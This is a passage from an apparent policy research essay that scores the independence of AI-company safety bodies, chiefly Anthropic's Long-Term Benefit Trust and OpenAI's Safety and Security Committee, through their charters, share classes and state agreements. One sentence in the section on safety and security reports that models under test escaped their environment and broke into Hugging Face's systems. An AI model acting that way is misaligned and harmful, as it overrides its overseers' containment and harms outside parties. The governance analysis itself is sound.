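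Rules on financial interests tend to cover company stock but may omit a spouse's shares, a stake in a major supplier, or founders' donations to a member's employer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest for outside auditors of AI companies, and cooling-off periods before people move between auditor and company. It also notes that many experts on advanced AI hold equity in the companies that develop it. A strict rule against such holdings may therefore leave a safety body with members who are independent but know little about AI.

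### Powers and resources

A safety body can have many duties but no decisions to make. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* lists six possible responsibilities: advising the directors, overseeing releases, supporting risk assessments, reviewing risk management, interpreting ethical principles and hearing from whistleblowers. A body with all of these except release oversight might never face a decision that management cared about.

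Even if a body covers important decisions, its powers may depend on triggers that never occur. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent supervisor inside each AI company who could stop the company from starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability level, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. The paper warns that a company could write the list of triggers so that it never applies. For instance, management could set the capability threshold just above the level the next model is likely to reach.

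The CWN index gives only 0.2 to a central bank law under which the executive decides but must follow due process and let the bank protest. The sheet gives an advisory body 0. The power to replace directors scores 0.5 because it can change later decisions but may take too long to stop the release in dispute. Even a full veto can be ineffective, for example if the members must be unanimous to use it, or if a model counts as approved when they don't reply within two days. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop something is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. A charter could therefore require regular drills in which the body orders a halt and an outsider confirms that work has stopped.

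Rights to information fail if the principal controls the people who prepare it. In Caputo's example, OpenAI's board in 2024 could veto management's decisions on dangerous models, but it learned about the dangers from staff groups. The chief executive appointed the members of one of these groups, the Safety Advisory Group, and they had no protection from removal. The group could recommend doing nothing about a risk if it decided the risk was not a real problem. A right to read every report does not help if staff are afraid to write a worrying one, so the sheet gives full marks only for direct access to test results and employees.

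Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend paying supervisors from a fund to which all the AI companies contribute, so that no company can cut off its overseers' money. They suggest asking who can fire the supervisors and who pays their pensions. They also describe NASA's rule that software that could endanger astronauts must be checked by a team with its own technical methods, managers and budget, because one kind of independence is not enough. A clause promising a safety body "adequate" funds would fail this test if management decided what was adequate.

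A safety body without its own staff might rely on an internal audit team. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a team that continually assesses the company's risk management, reports directly to the board and is independent of senior management. Such a team would help a safety body only if its reports reached the body unedited and management could not punish the auditors through their pay or promotion.

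### Keeping the body in existence

The power to amend or abolish the body can lie outside its charter. A company might promise never to change the charter without the consent of the body's members, then move its most advanced research to a subsidiary that the charter does not cover. Requiring a large majority of shareholders to approve changes may offer little protection if the founders hold enough votes to meet the requirement alone.

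A legal requirement would prevent a company from abolishing its safety body. The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. A company could still fill the committee with friends of the chief executive unless the law also covered appointments and removal.

The sheet gives full marks for enforcement only if both the safety body and an outsider, such as a state attorney general, can sue, because captured members would not go to court. Even then, a lawsuit may come too late, since a court that returns a dismissed member to office still can't recall a model whose weights have been available for anyone to download.

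Publication is a weak safeguard if the public charter refers to side agreements that remain secret.

### Average or weakest link?

Two bodies can swap places in a ranking depending on how a researcher combines the answers. Suppose the sheet had only four equally weighted features: appointment, terms, removal and amendment. The table compares three invented bodies.

| Body | Scores | Average | Minimum | Product |
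|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well protected, but its principal can abolish it at will | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Half protected throughout | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Well protected, and abolition needs outside agreement | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The body that its principal can abolish at will scores as more independent than the one with partial protection on every feature if we average the feature scores, but less independent if we take their minimum or product.

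Averaging makes sense when each feature adds some protection regardless of the others. A body with its own lawyers is better off than one without, even if its access to test results is limited. Averaging also limits the effect of coding mistakes. One wrong answer among 11 can move the average by at most 0.09, but it can move the minimum from 1 to 0.

The minimum is the better rule when the principal can choose how to attack the safety body. A principal that wants to silence the body will probably use the easiest means, and strict rules on dismissal won't help if it can abolish the body. The seesaw effect in central banks, where politicians turned to appointments as governors' legal protection grew, is some evidence that principals behave this way.

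Someone can abolish almost any institution, however. A legislature can repeal a central bank's statute, and if every power to abolish scored 0, the minimum would be 0 for both the Bundesbank and a committee that a chief executive could dissolve at will. The sheet therefore gives 0 for amendment only when the principal can act alone by an ordinary decision. An unwritten norm may still protect such a body, but that protection belongs in a separate de facto score.

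Multiplying scores suits safeguards that must all work together. If each score were the probability that a safeguard holds, and the safeguards failed independently, the product would be the probability that they all hold. But a 0.5 on this sheet is not a probability, so the product of 0.0005 for a body with 0.5 on all 11 features has no useful meaning. Multiplication is more reasonable for a pair of features. Melton and Ginsburg found that selection and removal rules protected judges in combination, which would justify multiplying those two scores.

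A company may need only one good overseer, in which case the highest score among its overseers is a better measure than the average. In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 25 per cent for oversight by a board committee and 75 per cent for oversight by another body, while OpenAI scored 90 and 0. Taking the higher score puts OpenAI ahead by 90 to 75, whereas the averages, 50 per cent for Anthropic and 45 for OpenAI, make the companies look similar and mediocre. There is no good reason to take the lower score, which would put Anthropic ahead by 25 to 0.

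For a safety body, a mixture of rules seems best. Scope and force measure power, so they should have their own score. Researchers can average the other nine features and cap the result at the lower of the scores for removal and amendment, because a principal could use a gap in either to neutralise an otherwise perfect body. Under this rule, a body that its principal can abolish at will scores 0. Researchers should also publish all the individual answers, so that readers who prefer another rule can apply it.

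### Clauses that nobody has published

A secret clause is a different problem from a silent charter, because the coder doesn't know what the rule is.

Suppose a charter has ten equally weighted clauses, each scored from 0 to 1. The company has published only six, and a coder gives them a total of 4.5 points. Counting the unpublished clauses as 0 gives 4.5/10, or 0.45. Leaving them out gives 4.5/6, or 0.75. The true score lies between 0.45 and 0.85, because the four unpublished clauses could add anywhere from 0 to 4 points.

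Scoring secret clauses as 0 puts the burden of proof on the company. This is reasonable for a regulator or customer deciding whether to rely on the body, and Failure First similarly argues that nobody should presume independence that outsiders can't assess. But it can mislead as a measurement. When the Future of Life Institute analyzed whistleblowing policies, it gave 0 wherever it had no information. Google DeepMind hasn't published its policy but described it in the Institute's survey, and scored 5.6 out of 10, close to Anthropic's 5.7. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, skipped the survey's whistleblowing questions and scored 0, which may reflect a lack of protection or only the missing answers.

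Leaving secret clauses out of the score favours companies that publish selectively. A company with a strong clause usually has a reason to publish it, so secrecy is some evidence that a clause is weak, though the company may have promised investors confidentiality or followed its lawyers' usual practice.

A range of scores is the most accurate choice, and partial information can narrow it. If the coder learns from a summary that a large majority of shareholders can amend the charter without the body's consent, but not how large that majority must be, the coder can rule out a score of 1. To choose between 0.5 and 0, the coder needs to know whether the principal holds enough votes to act alone.

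When the total score is capped, one secret clause can leave it almost entirely uncertain. Suppose a company publishes everything except the amendment clause, members are fully protected from removal, and the other published features average 0.8. The body's independence score could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.8, and publishing the amendment clause would narrow that range more than publishing any number of other clauses.

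## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust on paper

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. That day, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* who could say no if the company's commercial interests conflicted with its commitment to responsible AI. Formally, the board of directors has that power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the board's seven members, and the company's seven co-founders hold enough votes to elect the other three.

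### One share and four seats

The Trust's power over the board comes from a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. It carries no vote on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that the share has no expiry date.

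The Trust gained the power to elect a majority of Anthropic's board in stages. Under the 2023 design, it could at first elect one of five directors, and its share of the board grew as time passed and the company raised money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the Trust's right to elect four of seven directors to February 2026.

Anthropic now has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A.

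| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
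| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the powers of Class T and Class F together, because they apply to different decisions. Class F controls three board seats and most matters put to shareholders, while Class T controls only who fills the Trust's seats.

### The trustees

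The Trust has places for five trustees. They choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board. Each trustee serves a one-year term, with no limit on the number of terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the Trust's designers, explained these rules that year in the essay *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They wrote that the company wanted the trustees to be independent but also to work closely with it. Trustees therefore had to consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but did not need their agreement. The one-year terms would make trustees answer regularly to their peers.

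A one-year term would score 0 on the CWN index, which scores terms only by length. That seems too low here, because Anthropic can't threaten a trustee with non-renewal if the other trustees decide on renewals. But a majority of the trustees could decline to renew a dissenting colleague within a year, so the rule protects the trustees as a group better than it protects any one of them.

Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, and Lichtenberg reports that they may not directly hold company stock. That rule would not stop a trustee's employer from accepting or hoping for a donation from one of Anthropic's founders. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity, and some trustees work for nonprofits. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, for example, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

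### Notice without a veto

The trustees have a broad right to request information and resources from the company. Under the 2023 agreement that Morley and colleagues described, a request had to be reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, and the company could refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. Test results for a dangerous model would not obviously fall under either exception, but the company would be the first to decide whether they did.

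The Trust also gets advance notice of some major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the certificate of incorporation (the company's charter) in force shortly before the listing, and gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model or of a majority of the company's shares. The Trust would therefore at least hear beforehand if Anthropic tried to move its most advanced work out of the Trust's reach.

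Sources disagree about whether the Trust can stop such actions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the Trust can block important decisions. However, the designers mention only that the Trust receives notice, and Popular AI reports that the S-1 explicitly denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Loops assumes that notice gives the Trust time to act through its directors. This reading fits the documents best. If the trustees object to a release, they must persuade or replace the directors, and the model may be out before they finish.

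Anthropic said in 2026 that the Trust provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but the check is indirect. Anthropic justified this in 2023 by arguing that public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict in everyday decisions, so it did not expect the Trust to intervene in them. It wanted the Trust for extreme events, where the company's decisions could affect people who have no contract with it and therefore can't bargain for protection. For example, the Trust could give the company's leaders a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if competitors released theirs first. But a dangerous release may look like an ordinary commercial decision until something goes wrong.

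Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, may give the Trust a more regular role. In an early version, Anthropic promised to share the results of safety evaluations promptly with the board and the Trust, and to send both a quarterly report on how well it was following the policy. The Trust's role in the current version is less certain. *The Filing*, a 2026 blog post on thesythesis.ai, says that the Trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports. If that is correct, the trustees can check what the company tells them, which is valuable for a body of outsiders, but this power would not let them halt a release.

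### The founders' share

The single Class F share belongs to a company whose members are the seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president and the chair of its board. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, even if Anthropic issues more stock. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and only in that case do public shareholders gain influence. The share disappears once the company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

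The filing justifies this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The arrangement protects the Trust from one of its principals, the outside investors, who can't win a general vote against united founders. It doesn't protect the Trust from the founders, two of whom run the company that the Trust is meant to check.

The Trust may become stronger if the founders leave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because it would still elect four directors while the general vote would be spread among many shareholders. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any new investor trying to win the remaining seats.

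The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The Trust's votes therefore allow a founder to sit on the committee that hears about new trustees in advance and can reportedly challenge one of the Trust's choices of director.

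### The fourth seat

*Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that one of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the Trust elects this person, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can challenge the decision by refusing to approve it and sending it to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

Two other accounts broadly support this description of the rule. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reports that one of the Trust's seats requires additional approval. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees probably vote through their Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) adds that employees lose this stock if they go to work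 for a competitor.

Suppose that, on a board of seven, the designated director starts to side with the three directors whom the founders elect. The Trust tries to remove this director, but the committee refuses and the employees vote to keep them. The founders' side then has a four-to-three majority, even though the Trust formally elects most of the board.

The committee and employees can apparently reject the Trust's candidate but can't install their own, so a standoff would leave the fourth seat empty and the board evenly divided. According to loops, the certificate in force before the listing let the chief executive break most ties on the board, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that rule stayed in force after the listing, an empty seat would favour management.

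It is hard to predict how employees would vote. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. 凤凰网 observes that Anthropic's structure seems to formalize this kind of employee power. Employees who worry about safety might support the Trust against management. But employees are not neutral, because management controls their jobs and many have a financial interest in the company's success.

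### Can shareholders abolish the Trust?

In 2023, the designers described three ways to change the Trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on an amendment. The trustees and the directors could do the same until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend the Trust without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe". It considered the Trust an experiment and thought few people get such a design right the first time, so it wanted to be able to correct mistakes even if the trustees disagreed. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power, because the company would have more experience by then and the stakes would be higher.

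Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that the failsafe might make the Trust powerless. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or said how large the supermajority had to be, so outsiders could not rule out that a few large investors could abolish the Trust whenever it displeased them. The threat alone might keep trustees from provoking those investors. Stein-Perlman also asked why Anthropic would keep the terms secret if they were strong.

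Part of this objection has since weakened. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, said in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and would not count towards any supermajority. Stein-Perlman later learned the approval threshold set in an earlier version of the company's certificate and tentatively judged it reasonable, but still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement.

On 7 October 2026, loops reported that the current certificate contained no way for other shareholders to override the Trust. It allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes consented. Loops inferred that the override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. A separate Voting Agreement that might affect how the Trust chose directors was also unpublished.

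On 22 October, Bilanz still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed. The S-1 appeared four days later with 33 exhibits, including, according to Rijo, "the trust and founder agreements". Anthropic therefore appears to have published the agreement that critics had requested for more than two years.

凤凰网 reports that the Trust will continue until holders of 85 per cent of the common stock vote to end it, or until it decides to end itself with the board's approval. Because loops found no override in the October certificate, the 85 per cent figure probably comes from the trust agreement or from the new charter that Anthropic adopted for the listing. The figure is second-hand and translated, and it is unclear which shares count.

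If the Class F share counts, abolishing the Trust would require the founders and investors to act together. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, so investors could not reach the required 85 per cent without the founders. The founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 per cent of the Class A votes, some of which they hold themselves.

If only Class A shares count, the founders have much less influence. The seven founders each hold about 240 million shares, together roughly a tenth of all Anthropic stock. At least a third of the stock is non-voting Class N, so the founders hold about 15 per cent of Class A, close to what they would need to block a vote to end the Trust. That stake will shrink as they give their shares away, unless they keep the votes. Dario Amodei already votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies. The founders' stake will also shrink if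 partners such as Amazon sell their Class N shares, because these generally become voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Even so, 85 per cent would be very hard to reach in a listed company if the rule counts all shares, voted or not, since many small shareholders never vote.

On either reading, it now looks unlikely that a few investors could quietly abolish the Trust, as Stein-Perlman originally feared. The fourth seat is a more serious weakness, because anyone who won over the designated director, the nominating committee and a majority of the employees could neutralise the Trust without an 85 per cent supermajority. The Trust's power to end itself is another potential weakness, because trustees who had come to share management's views could give up the Class T share without a shareholder vote.

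### Scoring the Trust

The table applies the coding sheet to the Trust and gives a range wherever a term is uncertain. It treats the founders and management as one principal because founders hold the company's top posts. Outside investors are the other principal. Some scores rely on the designers' 2023 description, which later amendments may have made out of date.

| Feature | The Trust's terms | Independence from founders and management | Independence from outside investors |
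|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Trustees choose new trustees | 1 | 1 |
| Terms | One year, renewable without limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Removal | Rule during a term unclear | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Interests | No direct stockholding; rule after leaving unclear | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Scope | No direct say over training, use or release | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Force | Can replace directors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
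| Information | Broad right to ask, with exceptions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resources | Can request them from the company | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Amendment | Shareholder supermajority, reportedly 85 per cent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Enforcement | The Trust and some long-term stockholders | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Publication | Agreements filed, possibly with cuts | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

Several of these scores are debatable. A strict coder would give scope a 0, because the Trust makes no decisions about models. A more generous coder might give it 0.5, because the Trust hears about some model transfers and can reportedly ask for outside reviews of risk reports.

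Amendment scores 0.5 even if the 85 per cent figure is wrong, because any threshold above 50.1 per cent would force the founders to find allies. It does not score 1 because the vote does not need the trustees' consent. The sheet fits investors less well because it has no category for a principal that can act alone but only by an extraordinary majority.

Enforcement is the only feature on which the two principals differ. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. Stein-Perlman initially worried that this was another way to control the trustees, but later heard that it was a normal feature of Delaware law and would matter only if the Trust broke its own rules. The Trust can presumably also go to court as a stockholder. Long-term stockholders are outsiders in a dispute with the founders, which could justify a score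 of 1, but they are on the investors' side in a dispute with investors. Neither the company's announcement nor the designers' essay mentions a public enforcer, such as a state attorney general.

Power, which covers scope and force, averages between 0.25 and 0.5. Even 0.25 may be too high, because the score for force is based on the assumption that the Trust can replace the directors who made a bad decision, and it can freely replace only three of the seven.

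The other nine features average between 0.44 and 0.78 for independence from the founders and management, and between 0.44 and 0.72 for independence from investors. A rule caps this average at the lower of the scores for removal and amendment, so the Trust scores 0 if the company or its shareholders can remove a trustee at will and exactly 0.5 if they can't, whatever the answers to the remaining questions. Neither the 2023 announcement nor the designers' essay says who can remove a trustee during a term. The score is more likely 0.5, because letting the company remove trustees at will would contradict its description of the Trust as independent, but only the text of the trust agreement can settle the question.

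To score above 0.5, the Trust would need the strongest protection against removal and a right to refuse any amendment. Anthropic withheld the right to refuse amendments because it wanted to be able to correct a failed experiment. That aim is reasonable, since trustees whom nobody could overrule might also make dangerous mistakes, but withholding the right makes the Trust less independent.

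## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on paper

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can order the company not to release a model, which Anthropic's Trust can't do. But it is a committee of a board most of whose members also govern the business the SSC oversees. The SSC's legal position has changed twice since OpenAI created it in May 2024.

### From advisers to overseers

OpenAI (2024) named chief executive Sam Altman and three other directors to lead the original SSC and added five senior employees, among them the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company. The SSC could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards.

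After that review, the board adopted a recommendation to make the SSC independent. From September 2024 it had four members, none of them employees: Zico Kolter as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The committee gained the authority to delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed, and to approve the framework that set launch criteria. But OpenAI wrote that the SSC would oversee launches "along with the full board", where Altman still had a seat. The announcement left open what would happen if the SSC wanted a delay and the rest of the board did not.

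Three months later, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the plan, notes that the nonprofit would have run charitable projects and kept only the powers of a minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object. They agreed not to in October 2025, after OpenAI revised the plan and made about 20 commitments, several about the SSC. This fits Gilardi's finding that governments give up control over regulators mainly when they need someone else's confidence.

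### What OpenAI promised California

The restructuring left two organisations, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the PBC's stock when the deal closed, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

OpenAI made its commitments to California in a 28-clause memorandum (California Attorney General, 2025). Clause 9 keeps the SSC within the Foundation and requires the PBC to sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Under clause 11, the SSC can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. Because those thresholds don't bind the SSC, it has some goal independence as well as a choice of means.

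Clause 8 suspends the usual balancing duty of a PBC's directors on safety and security issues. On those issues, directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. For example, they must ignore the revenue the company would lose by delaying a model for another month of safety testing, though they can consider revenue when they set the model's price.

The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, objects that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. One director could still reason that a dangerous model doesn't benefit humanity, but another could argue that people benefit from getting new models sooner. The memorandum also requires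 the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter, whose principles include long-term safety, and to use it as a guide to the mission.

Clause 10 bars the SSC's chair from the PBC's board but lets him attend all meetings of the board and its committees. He receives everything that PBC directors regularly receive, along with anything else they get about safety and security. This right is useful, but it gives him no more information than the directors have, so if managers kept a worrying test result from the board, he would not see it either.

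Clause 13 gives the Foundation a wider right. The PBC must give it, free of charge, the staff, research, models and services that it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. On paper this is stronger than the Trust's right to request information and resources, since Anthropic can refuse those requests on certain grounds. But the right belongs to the Foundation, so if the SSC wanted 20 engineers to check the company's tests, it might have to persuade the Foundation's board to demand them.

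### Hiring and firing directors

The Foundation holds the PBC's Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them at any time. These shares are unrelated to Anthropic's Class N shares, which are non-voting. The Trust, by comparison, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors.

Other shareholders can't appoint a PBC director, but they can remove one. Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's certificate of incorporation requires two-thirds of the shareholder vote for a removal and lets the other shareholders remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 per cent to keep a director, the others would need 66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points, or about 90 per cent of their own votes. Microsoft could block that by refusing to support the removal. Even if the removal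 succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Investors therefore have little power over the PBC's directors, and the removal rule doesn't apply to the Foundation's board or the SSC.

The chief executive has better protection than the directors. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports evidence from David Schizer, a Columbia University law professor, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Before the restructuring, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman. Dismissing him now takes two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors. There appear to be eight of these, so any three could block his dismissal. The Foundation's board could presumably get around this rule by replacing PBC directors first. The SSC can stop a model's release, but it has no published power to dismiss Altman or replace PBC directors.

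### Two boards, mostly the same people

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI said the overlap would "avoid fragmented governance". It does spare the company disputes between the two boards, but such a dispute is how a nonprofit would control a business that had strayed from its mission.

Because of this overlap, Foundation directors deciding whether to replace the PBC's board are mostly deciding whether to replace themselves. Not For Private Gain argued that if most directors were loyal primarily to the PBC, the nonprofit's control would be nearly meaningless and would serve mainly to strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on the duties directors owe to each board. The PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide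 this training, which includes when to put the Foundation first.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, a critic of the deal, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His argument was about past conduct, and Kolter has since testified that the SSC formally asked for two delays.

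Even if the boards did not overlap, the Foundation's directors would still belong to a charity whose wealth depends on OpenAI's commercial success. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed, and it will receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this bonus might bias the SSC towards speed. The Trust doesn't have this problem, because its special share carries no claim on Anthropic's profits.

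### Paul Christiano and the second seat

Clause 14 was meant to reduce the overlap between the two boards. It required at least one "current NFP director" besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring. By July 2026, OpenAI had increased the overlap by adding two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is to recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not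 on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's version of the requirement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires only that two directors, including the SSC's chair, not serve on the PBC's board. California's version is less clear because of the word "current". If it means someone who was already a director in October 2025, he doesn't qualify. OpenAI's statement that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board supports this reading. If "current" means a director in office at the deadline, he qualifies. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is hostile to OpenAI on most points, accepts that he meets the requirement.

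The overlap between the boards is about the same under either reading of the clause. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors (82 per cent) now serve on both boards. If an existing director had left the PBC's board instead, the figure would have been eight of ten (80 per cent). Either way, two directors owe their loyalty to the nonprofit alone, which was presumably the purpose of the clause, but they are far from a majority.

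### What counts as safety and security

The memorandum does not define "safety and security", although the SSC's approval right and the directors' duty to ignore profits both depend on the phrase. Under Clause 8, safety and security issues include everything SSC members do in that role. But their role is to approve actions on safety and security, so the clause is partly circular.

The phrase clearly covers model releases. The SSC also oversees safety practices in "model development", which should include the testing of unreleased models. This became important in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. A power to halt releases can't prevent harm from a model that hasn't been released. Contracts are harder to classify. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to disclose whether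 the SSC had reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. The phrase may not cover lobbying against a safety law at all.

Vague wording favours whoever classifies a decision first, which will usually be management. If managers treat a new military contract as an ordinary sale, the SSC may never receive it, and the PBC's directors may weigh the revenue. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, was also out of date. It dated from April 2025, and Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that it still did not reflect the SSC's move to the Foundation's board or the agreed power to halt a deployment.

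### Three unpublished documents

The SSC's authority comes from a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the independent committee. OpenAI has not published the consent, and the memorandum quotes only a phrase from it. The contract that gives the SSC its approval right and the agreement on staff and services for the Foundation are also unpublished. The memorandum says that the approval right should be consistent with "current practice" before the restructuring, but outsiders can't check what that practice was.

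These documents could show whether the Foundation's full board can overrule the SSC, how many members must agree to a halt, and whether a model counts as approved if members don't answer in time. The public can't see them, but OpenAI must give California's attorney general the approval contract and any material amendments to it, so the regulator can notice a weak clause.

### A stock market listing

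OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents in June 2026. It had not decided when to go public, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). A listing would not automatically end the Foundation's control, which lasts as long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares or to make charter changes that single them out for harm. With some exceptions, it also needs approval to create other shares that can vote in director elections.

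However, the Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, and it could approve new terms to make a listing more attractive. Nine of the 11 people making that decision would also be directors of the company seeking to raise money from the listing. Issuing new shares could also weaken the Foundation's position in a vote to remove a director. If its stake fell from 26 to 20 per cent, the other shareholders would need about 83 per cent of their own votes, instead of 90 per cent, to remove a director it supported.

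The SSC's approval right rests on its separate contract, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the right would continue after a listing. Nothing in the memorandum ends the right when the PBC goes public. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice to California before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. It also requires advance notice of a material change to the SSC's authority, but sets no minimum period.

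### What the attorneys general can enforce

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's written consent. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who, in OpenAI's case, are all of humanity.

Not For Private Gain reads these powers broadly. In principle, an attorney general could act if the Foundation's directors kept PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. But to challenge the SSC, the attorney general would have to find out in time and show that it had failed in its duty, which would be difficult if its members could give a plausible technical reason for approving the model.

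Other clauses help the state stay informed. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet California officials twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. The attorney general can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review transactions that require 21 days' notice. Notice does not give the state a veto, so it would still have to persuade OpenAI or a court to stop a harmful change. The memorandum gives employees and the public no right to enforce it.

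Clause 17, the easiest promise to check, requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain had found no report by September 2026, and none appears to have come out by early December, more than a month after the restructuring's first anniversary. The clause sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI may not yet have broken it.

### Scoring the committee

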